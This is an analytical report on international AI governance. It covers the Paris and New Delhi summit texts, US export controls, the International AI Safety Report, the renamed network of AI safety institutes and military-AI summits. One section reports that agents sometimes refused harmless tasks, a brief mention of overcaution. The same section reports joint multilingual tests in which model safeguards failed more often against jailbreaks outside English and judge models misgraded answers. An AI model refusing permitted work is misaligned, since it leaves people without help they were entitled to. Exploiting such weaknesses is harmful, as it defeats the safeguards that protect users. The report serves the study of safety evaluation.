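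The US and UK refusals to sign the Paris statement did not change its text, which some 60 governments and organisations endorsed, but they did affect how people saw the summit. CSIS noted that news coverage was mostly about the two countries. According to RUSI, several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list, though this does not necessarily mean that they refused to sign.

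Vance's speech may have had more effect on European regulation than on the declaration. Hersey reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after him and promised to cut bureaucracy. Within hours the Commission said it was dropping a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. It is very unlikely to have made that decision the same day, so the speech was probably one part of a longer period of pressure.

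### Why both governments endorsed the New Delhi text

A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The text on the Indian foreign ministry's website (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists them among 90 countries, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration is quite different from the Paris statement.

| Subject | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
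| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; governments commend Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust"; no use of the words "safe" or "safety" |
| Risks | Risks to "information integrity" | None named; understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important |
| Global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | No mention of the UN or of governance; cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
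| Inclusion | Inequalities, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Affordable access for all countries and "all sections of society"; no mention of human rights or gender |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient AI, given its demands on energy and natural resources |
| Market power | Avoiding "market concentration" | No mention of it |
| Companies | Governments note earlier voluntary commitments | Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

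The New Delhi text would have met nearly all the conditions that The Times attributed to Washington a year earlier. It does not mention existential risk or the UN, and its remaining language on the environment is mostly about efficiency. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under three pages, compared with once in the Paris statement.

Inclusion survived best between the Paris and New Delhi texts, but its meaning shifted from largely rights and equality to cheaper and wider access to AI. That suits the United States, which wants other countries to buy American AI, but it also suits India, so the wording does not prove American pressure. Leaked drafts show roughly when the Paris text changed. Without similar drafts from New Delhi, it is impossible to tell whether India removed mention of the UN to get an American signature or never included it.

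Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that might grow into supranational constraints. He thinks Washington's position changed because the Paris statement opened the door to such constraints and the New Delhi Declaration did not. This explanation fits the texts well, even though the Council of the European Union had classed the Paris statement as non-binding too. The difference is that governments in Paris supported UN bodies that might one day recommend rules.

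The American delegation said much the same thing more bluntly in New Delhi. According to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, led the delegation and spoke on 20 February, before the declaration came out. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve particular people's needs. A year earlier, Vance had still asked for international regulatory regimes that fostered AI rather than strangling it.

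The speech is also the best documentary evidence for the reports from Paris. Kratsios criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenched the biggest companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He described the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum with an atmosphere of fear. These remarks cover everything on the reported list of American conditions. They make it considerably more likely that American negotiators set those conditions in February 2025, though they do not prove it.

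Kratsios also thought the series had not changed enough. He welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names, but was not sure it was much more than cosmetic. The declaration his government endorsed does not refer to any earlier summit.

Kratsios offered American technology in place of global governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. It also lists a new World Bank fund, loans from American agencies, and a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, that would send technical volunteers abroad. According to Kratsios, a country becomes sovereign in AI by owning and using the best technology available, and it would fall behind if it tried to build everything itself.

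Under one item on the list, the US standards agency, NIST, would help industry develop common standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This looks a good deal like governance. Kratsios said the United States did not want to impose global standards. But if most of the world's agents come from American companies, the standards those companies agree on with NIST may well become global without any summit discussing them.

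Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The declaration omits global governance and contains little on security beyond a line about the importance of understanding it better. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. A British government that refused the Paris text for being too vague should have found this one at least as hard to accept. Most likely, either Britain objected in Paris to something it didn't want to name, or American support mattered more than ministers admitted.

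### Model access and the G7 in Evian

The United States can influence a summit by refusing to sign only if there is a text to sign, but its control over technology gives it influence even without one, because other governments depend on what it controls. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI, and nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in G7 countries in 2025 were American. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States.

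In June 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could restrict foreigners' access to American AI models by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Osmonbekov reported the decision during the G7 summit in Evian, France, which ran from 15 to 17 June.

The Evian meeting was not part of the AI summit series, but many of the same governments and companies took part. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted it, and 11 heads of AI companies attended, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. France could set the programme, but the American controls gave the leaders another subject to discuss. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, expected the controls to be a "key topic" in the talks on AI. He told Osmonbekov that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" because the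 controls treated users outside the United States differently.

The controls also undercut the American offer in New Delhi. Kratsios had criticised the Biden administration there for a framework that restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. He had promised foreign governments AI infrastructure that would be theirs to keep. Less than four months later, his government restricted even close allies' access to two leading American models.

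It is uncertain how much this weight helped the United States in negotiations. There is no sign that Washington offered access to models in return for changes to a G7 text. Analysts mostly thought it would get what it wanted without asking. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, expected officials to weaken any references to AI governance because of American opposition to multilateral agreements. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Osmonbekov that pledges to include developing countries would get little or no interest from the United States. Both articles came out before the meeting ended, so they are evidence of what governments expected rather than what they agreed.

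Using this kind of power also gives other countries a reason to depend less on the United States. Before the Evian summit, the European Commission had already proposed measures to boost EU-owned chipmaking and cloud computing, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with public money for its own infrastructure. Scott also described efforts to build alliances, including new EU agreements with the Republic of Korea and Brazil in the week before Evian. Macron held a call with Xi Jinping shortly before the summit, which Matt Pearl of CSIS saw as an attempt to gain leverage by showing Washington that its allies had other partners. None of these plans would replace the leading American models soon, which is why the controls gave Washington influence in June 2026, but the plans might reduce that influence by the end of the decade.

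### Whether Washington and London act as one bloc

The United States and the United Kingdom have so far taken the same side on every main summit declaration. They endorsed the texts at Bletchley, in Seoul and in New Delhi, and refused the one in Paris. This is weak evidence that they act as a bloc, because Canada, France and Japan endorsed the same three texts. The two governments differed from these usual partners only in Paris.

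English-speaking countries also split in Paris. Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand signed the statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for what CSIS thought were "very different reasons". The United States reportedly objected that the text contained too much about the UN, inclusion and the environment, while the United Kingdom officially wanted more on governance and security. A redraft that satisfied one government might have made the text worse for the other.

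On the environment, Britain's conduct in Paris supports its claim that it decided for itself. It joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to the Irish Examiner. A government that simply copied the American position would not have joined a coalition for sustainable AI. Sunak's invitation to China in 2023 had shown similar independence.

Britain has an incentive to avoid opposing the United States where it can, and some British businesses want it to do so. The BBC reported that UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that the refusal would undercut Britain's credibility on AI safety. Because signing or rejecting a non-binding text has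 few direct consequences, one would expect Britain to adjust its position on summit declarations if it does so anywhere to match Washington's.

The American export controls make the idea of a bloc less convincing, because they gave Britain no special treatment. Britain was one of the six governments that Renda described as upset, and the controls treated its users as foreign, like those in France or Japan. On 23 June 2026, a week after the Evian summit, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was working on AI through the summit series, the G7, the UN and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This put Britain at odds with Kratsios over whether the UN should have a role.

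## The scientific report and the network of safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes came out of the summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and both continue. The British government announced the report, at first under another name, on 2 November 2023, the day Sunak met the smaller group at Bletchley. The countries at the summit had agreed to support it, but Britain settled most of the details. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) says that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the new report. The government promised him a secretariat, gave the report a "narrowly defined scope" of frontier AI, and ruled out policy recommendations.

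The report's second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out just before the New Delhi summit. Britain also commissioned this edition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Of the 14 people in the secretariat, nine work at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the research institute in Quebec where Bengio is based. The British Crown owns the copyright, and readers with questions write to a British ministry. Britain must therefore pay at least part of the cost.

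Other governments take part through an advisory panel. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, shows a seat for each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley and for the EU, the OECD and the UN. Most governments nominated officials or academics, but Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer.

The panel has little power over the text. Its members give "technical feedback only", the writers use that feedback where they think it appropriate, and Bengio has the final responsibility. In 2024 the UK government said that the principles behind the report drew on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and no government can do that with this report. This prevents governments from deleting awkward findings. It also makes the choice of writers much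 more important than the choice of panel members.

### Where the writers work

The table below covers the 33 people whom Bengio and colleagues name as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of the writing group. It sorts them by the country of their institution and leaves out Bengio, the advisers and the reviewers.

| Country of institution | Writers |
| --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
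| United States | 11 |
| Canada | 2 |
| France | 2 |
| Germany | 2 |
| China | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 |
| Independent, or base unclear | 3 |

Of the 30 writers with a clear base, 24 work for institutions in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for a Chinese institution. No writer works for an institution in Africa, Latin America, India, Japan or the Republic of Korea. An institution's address doesn't reveal a writer's nationality, and a few of the smaller organisations have staff in several countries. Reassigning those few organisations would not change the totals much.

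The people who comment on drafts are a more varied group. The 24 senior advisers include two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, one from Brazil and one from Chile. The outside reviewers include organisations from Kenya, Rwanda, India and Turkey. So people from the Global South mostly join the process after a draft has been written.

The field is also small, and some of the experts who summarise the evidence for the summits also advise governments on how to run them. Three of the 33 writers (Ng, Scott Singer and Lucia Velasco) helped write the 30-author memo on the future of the summit series, as did Bengio.

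### A narrower second edition without American support

The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well as the risks of frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues dropped those four subjects from the second edition to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They justified the focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on frontier risks, and said they wanted to complement work on broader harms, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

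Avoiding duplication is a sensible reason, but this is very close to the division of labour that British officials proposed in September 2023, when they kept frontier AI for their summit and left most other harms to other forums. It is probably the clearest case of Britain's original agenda outlasting its time as host. The overlap is only partial, because the second edition also has sections on the labour market and human autonomy, which were not among the two risks Britain chose.

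The report covered unequal access to AI fairly briefly. It noted that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It had no separate section on this gap or on how well AI performs in languages other than English. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, gave access more weight in his foreword. He wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South was closely tied to inclusion, and called fair access to computing power and data essential.

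The United States did not support the second edition. In July 2025 its nominee on the advisory panel was still Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition's panel list includes the other 29 countries but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final one. Their reasons are unknown, although Kratsios's attack on "speculative risks" in New Delhi later that month suggests one possible reason.

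The refusal probably had little effect on the report's contents. American officials had already commented on it, and a third of its writers work for American institutions. American experts influence the report separately from the American government, and only the government withdrew in 2026.

### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the leaders' statement in Seoul. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, the members listed research and testing among the network's four priorities and said they hoped that countries "at all stages of development" would share the benefits of AI.

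Most of the network's members are rich. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, France, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and Kenya. This is nearly the group that met on the second day at Bletchley and signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, except that Germany and Italy have no separate seat and Kenya is the only addition. Kenya is also the only African member, and China and India are absent. Four of the ten members are mainly English-speaking, and English has official status in three more: Kenya, Singapore and the EU.

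Both institutes announced around the Bletchley summit changed their names in 2025. In February, days after the Paris summit, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

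The British change was the smaller of the two. Misuse had been one of Britain's two chosen risks since 2023, and the new name mainly confirmed that discrimination was outside the institute's remit. The American name replaced safety with innovation, which fits Vance's speech in Paris, where he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Neither government closed its institute, and both kept testing models, but neither institute clearly covered Harris's "full spectrum" of risk any longer.

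The network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes". British officials called this a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift towards rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating AI. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records.

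The network's new technical name is easier for the Trump administration to accept, and the United States was still a member in July 2026. It is not publicly known whether Washington asked for the change. The network's work changed less than its name, because joint testing had been a priority from the start.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed its first guide to best practice. The guide is meant for third-party evaluators and covers matters such as how to choose a benchmark and what to record during a test. It builds on existing publications, "most notably" one by the American agency NIST, so American methods can spread through the network even when American officials take little part in its work. Other members' methods can spread too, since the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published advice on an open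 question in testing.

### What the joint tests found

The members have published three joint tests of AI models. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second and third are the best available evidence on whether testing in English misses failures, because the institutes gave the same models the same material in several languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the test's first results during the week of the Paris summit, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third test, which dealt with AI agents. That test had two strands,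 and only the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information compared languages in this way.

| | Second test (February 2025) | Third test, fraud and leaks (July 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading institute | Singapore | Singapore |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu |
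| What the models did | Answered questions and requests | Carried out tasks with simulated software tools |
| Amount of material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average rate of acceptable behaviour | 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | About 46% for one model, about 23% for the other |

The method was much the same both times. The institutes translated existing test prompts, nearly all in English, by machine and by hand. Singapore's institute then ran the models and had another AI model judge the results. Finally, people at the institutes who knew the languages judged the same results, and their judgments overrode the model's where the two differed.

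In the second test, the models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, by at most about 10 to 15 percentage points for either model. The gap affected widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Mandarin Chinese as well as those with less training data, such as Kiswahili. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At least one of the two models behaved acceptably in only about half of these cases in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so careless grading doesn't explain the result.

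English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the two models did about 8 and 14 points worse in English than in their best other language. When the Canadian team compared English with Cantonese, it found that a model was as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

The third test's results were less clear. Agents passed about 40% of tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall, but English did better with only one of the two models, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly, so the low pass rates partly reflect clumsiness. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

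Both tests found a more consistent problem with the judge models, which institutes use because nobody can read many thousands of answers by hand. In the second test, the judge's ratings differed from those of human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and the rate exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. Typically, a model gave a warning but helped anyway, and the judge's rating reflected only the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer, an answer that the judge rated as acceptable but the human annotator did not.

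In the third test, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the language and the judge. It was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese they were too strict.

An institute that tested these models only in English would therefore have missed some failures, mainly in jailbreaking. It might have missed more if it had tested them in many languages but left the grading to another model, even though its figures would have looked thorough. Each result comes from a single run, most languages had few annotators, and the models in the second test dated from 2024. The percentages are therefore limited evidence about today's leading systems, but any of those systems is worth checking for the same weakness in grading.

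Translation also limits what such tests can find. The Canadian team found a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that was meant to elicit help with copyright infringement. In Canada the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. Omissions are harder to notice. A translated English test will rarely include a type of fraud that is common in Nairobi but unknown in London. Kenya's institute began to fill this gap by writing ten new fraud tasks for the third test.

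### How much safety research is about English

The shortage of good tests in languages other than English goes back to the research that the institutes draw on. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared the safety of several models across languages and found more unsafe answers in every other language it covered than in English. For ChatGPT, the rate was about 1% in English and about 16% in the others. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving safety, found that English dominated them.

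*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises the broadest measurement, a survey by Yong and colleagues (2025) of nearly 300 publications on language model safety. The survey found a large and growing gap between English and other languages, and very little attention even to languages with plenty of data. Researchers also documented poorly which languages they had studied. This probably hides part of the problem, since readers may mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

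*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a more recent review, found that English dominated benchmarks, alignment methods and studies of attacks, even though the review excluded papers that dealt only with English.

But the reviewers also excluded papers written in any language other than English. The review is therefore good evidence that English-language research mostly studies English, but much weaker evidence of how much of all safety research is published in English rather than, say, Chinese.

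### Who ran the tests, and the case for the countries that did

Singapore led the multilingual work, rather than the United States or the United Kingdom, and has built a role in this area out of proportion to its size. Since late 2024 it has also run a multilingual challenge in which people from across Asia try to make AI systems misbehave. Nine countries took part in the first round and 14 in the latest, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, argued in New Delhi that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems made elsewhere but can turn science into policy and invest in testing, as reported in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

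The American institute helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third test, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the published records of all three tests to identify what each member had done. The paper distinguishes authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and access to models).

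The institutes that led each test had both kinds. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the third test, while Australia, France, the Republic of Korea and the EU ran models or variations of their own. Kenya's part grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, and its staff are credited as co-authors. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests, and Singapore's institute supplied the scoring methods for Kenya's tasks. India isn't a member of the network, so the network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. These were two of the three languages in which the judge models did worst.

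Canada is an exception to what otherwise looks like a split between rich and poor countries. It is rich, mostly English-speaking and a founding member of many international bodies, but it also has no documented model runs and spent the second test translating and annotating Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues accept that national income cannot explain the division of work, and that the records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role.

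Defenders of the leading countries usually argue that these countries had what the work required. Advanced testing needs specialists, expensive computers and the cooperation of companies that decide who may examine their models. Britain could second nine people to the report's secretariat, which few governments could match for a voluntary project. Velasco and colleagues similarly thought the early summits had benefited from hosts with expertise in AI safety, which later hosts might not have to the same degree.

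This argument is convincing about who was able to start the work. Without British money and staff there might have been no scientific report, and a slower process with equal shares for 30 countries could easily have missed the Seoul summit. The argument is strongest for testing unreleased models, because a company that lets two or three institutes test a model before release is unlikely to let 30 do so.

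That explanation works less well for the joint tests. Both models in the second one had open weights, so anyone could download and run them, and access to models can't be why Kenya didn't. A lack of computing power may be the reason. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computers on the public record. Useful work doesn't always need many computers, though. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects, and one of the two most independent, SAfriSenti in South Africa, ran on university hardware and some rented cloud services without outside funding.

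Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant in a joint test direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. The leading institutes would give up very little by doing this in tests of open models.

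## Summits on military AI

The AI summit series covers only civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea started these in The Hague in February 2023, about nine months before the Bletchley summit. The second was in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

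At the first of these summits, the United States wrote its own text and then asked other governments to endorse it, an approach it has not tried in the AI summit series.

### The American declaration

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The declaration was separate from the summit's own "call to action". According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published by the American Society of International Law, it internationalised principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted.

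The current version has ten measures. Two Pentagon advisers, one of whom had worked on the text, went through them line by line (Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). In short, states should:

- make their armed forces adopt the principles, and take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use AI lawfully
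- have senior officials oversee AI with serious consequences, including weapons
- take appropriate care and minimise unintended bias
- let their own defence staff audit how developers built a system
- train users so that they don't simply trust the machine
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life
- be able to deal with failures, for example by switching a system off

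The measures apply to payroll software as well as weapons, which explains some of their wording. Steene and Jenks defended the word "unintended" with the example of an army that deliberately sets its promotion software to favour soldiers with language skills.

Unlike a treaty, the declaration creates no new legal obligations, and it bans no weapon. Endorsing states promise to implement the measures and publish "appropriate information" about doing so, but nobody checks whether they do, and only a state's own defence staff must be able to audit its systems. Michael Klare, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), called the principles commendable but warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then violate them with impunity.

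At first, few governments supported even this text, and by the end of October 2023 the State Department had not announced a single endorsement. One obstacle was a provision to keep AI out of the use of nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* had treated this provision as the main news in the first version. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that some governments thought the provision legitimised nuclear weapons. The United States dropped it and reissued the text in November. Other governments could therefore change an American draft by declining to endorse it, although in this case the change removed the draft's most specific limit.

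Endorsements then came quickly. Steene and Jenks report 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, when Harris announced the first group in her London speech. Within two weeks, 45 states had joined the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The Pentagon's news service put the total at 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). Growth then slowed. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 endorsing states in March 2024, and Palayer and Bruun report 58 at the end of that year. The early endorsers included Britain but not China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post.

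### The states that wanted binding rules

Many governments wanted a treaty instead, at least for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Countries have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 agreement that now has 128 parties. An expert group has led the discussions since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

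Latin American governments were among the most persistent supporters of binding rules. Brazil, Chile and Austria proposed treaty negotiations in 2018. In February 2023, a week after the United States presented its declaration, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and issued a communiqué supporting a binding agreement.

The two camps put rival drafts to the Geneva group that May, but the group adopted neither. Fourteen states, nine of them Latin American, proposed a new protocol to the convention (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). The United States proposed articles that mostly restated conclusions the group had already accepted about existing law. Its six co-sponsors were Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom. Four of these seven states are mainly English-speaking,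 while none of the fourteen are.

The United States argued that the laws of war already apply to AI, so states mainly need guidance on following them. It also argued that a non-binding text leaves armed forces free to adapt as the technology changes, and that AI might reduce civilian deaths by giving commanders better information. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with machines choosing targets in mind.

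The two camps disagree most about specific limits. In 2024 New Zealand, Pakistan and others wanted to allow autonomous weapons only in places without civilians and only against objects, not people. Palayer and Bruun reported that Britain, Germany and Israel opposed such categorical limits because, in those countries' view, whether a use is lawful depends on the context.

By September 2025, 42 parties to the convention were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument. Their joint statement, which Brazil delivered, did not specify whether the instrument should be binding. The 42 included France, Germany, Italy and twelve Latin American countries. Ireland and New Zealand were the only mainly English-speaking countries in the group.

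The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the best chance so far to start treaty negotiations, which Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

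The conference gave the expert group two more years, until the end of 2028, to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. This goes slightly further than the group's previous task, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument, but falls well short of what most participating governments wanted.

### Whether the American text narrowed the choice

Some campaigners thought the American declaration was meant to prevent a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association also traced the declaration's origins to the Geneva talks, where many states had called for a ban.

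The United States plausibly intended the declaration to draw governments away from a treaty, since it had opposed a binding agreement for years and had suggested a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. But there is little sign that the declaration had this effect. Austria agreed to co-chair one of the declaration's working groups in March 2024. The following month it hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, with representatives of 144 countries, and it kept sponsoring UN resolutions on the subject. Support for negotiations in Geneva grew during the same period.

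Many governments seem to regard voluntary principles and binding rules as compatible. Of the 42 states behind the 2025 statement in Geneva, 22 have also endorsed the voluntary text from A Coruña, nearly all of them European. Only three of the twelve Latin American states in the group (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) have endorsed both, so Latin American governments seem more inclined than European ones to treat the two approaches as alternatives.

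The consensus rule did far more than the American draft to limit governments to voluntary principles. Even without the declaration, the United States and Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate in 2026. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

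### Three summits and a falling number of endorsements

The REAIM summits have produced only voluntary texts. The figure below for The Hague comes from the American law note, and the one for Seoul comes from Palayer and Bruun. The first figure for A Coruña comes from a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The later A Coruña figure is a count of the names in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry.

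| Summit and text | States endorsing | United States | United Kingdom | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Co-hosted and endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | Attended but did not endorse | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |

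The Korean government co-hosted the Seoul summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and the resulting text had endorsers from every continent. Regional meetings may have helped to widen interest. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago hosted conferences in 2023, and Sierra Leone hosted one for West African states in April 2024. However, these meetings were about autonomous weapons and were not preparation for the summit. The West African governments used theirs to call for urgent negotiations on binding rules. Regional outreach may have affected attendance in Seoul, but the number of endorsements rose by only six from the summit in The Hague, where Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa had not been among the endorsers.

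China refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul mainly because it included a commitment to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States had dropped a similar provision from its own declaration. The text from A Coruña has no such commitment, but China did not endorse it either.

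On military AI, the nuclear powers have more in common with each other than the English-speaking countries do. In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, notes that all the nuclear-armed states, including Britain and China, voted against it or abstained.

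### After Washington lost interest

The Trump administration ended the active American role in 2025. Just Security reported that the meetings and working groups around the declaration had stopped, and the list will probably stay at 58 endorsements. In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published an AI strategy that mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepted "any lawful use" of the technology. The United States had written the declaration's principles but could abandon the whole process without legal consequences. Klare had warned in 2023 that states could endorse the principles and ignore them.

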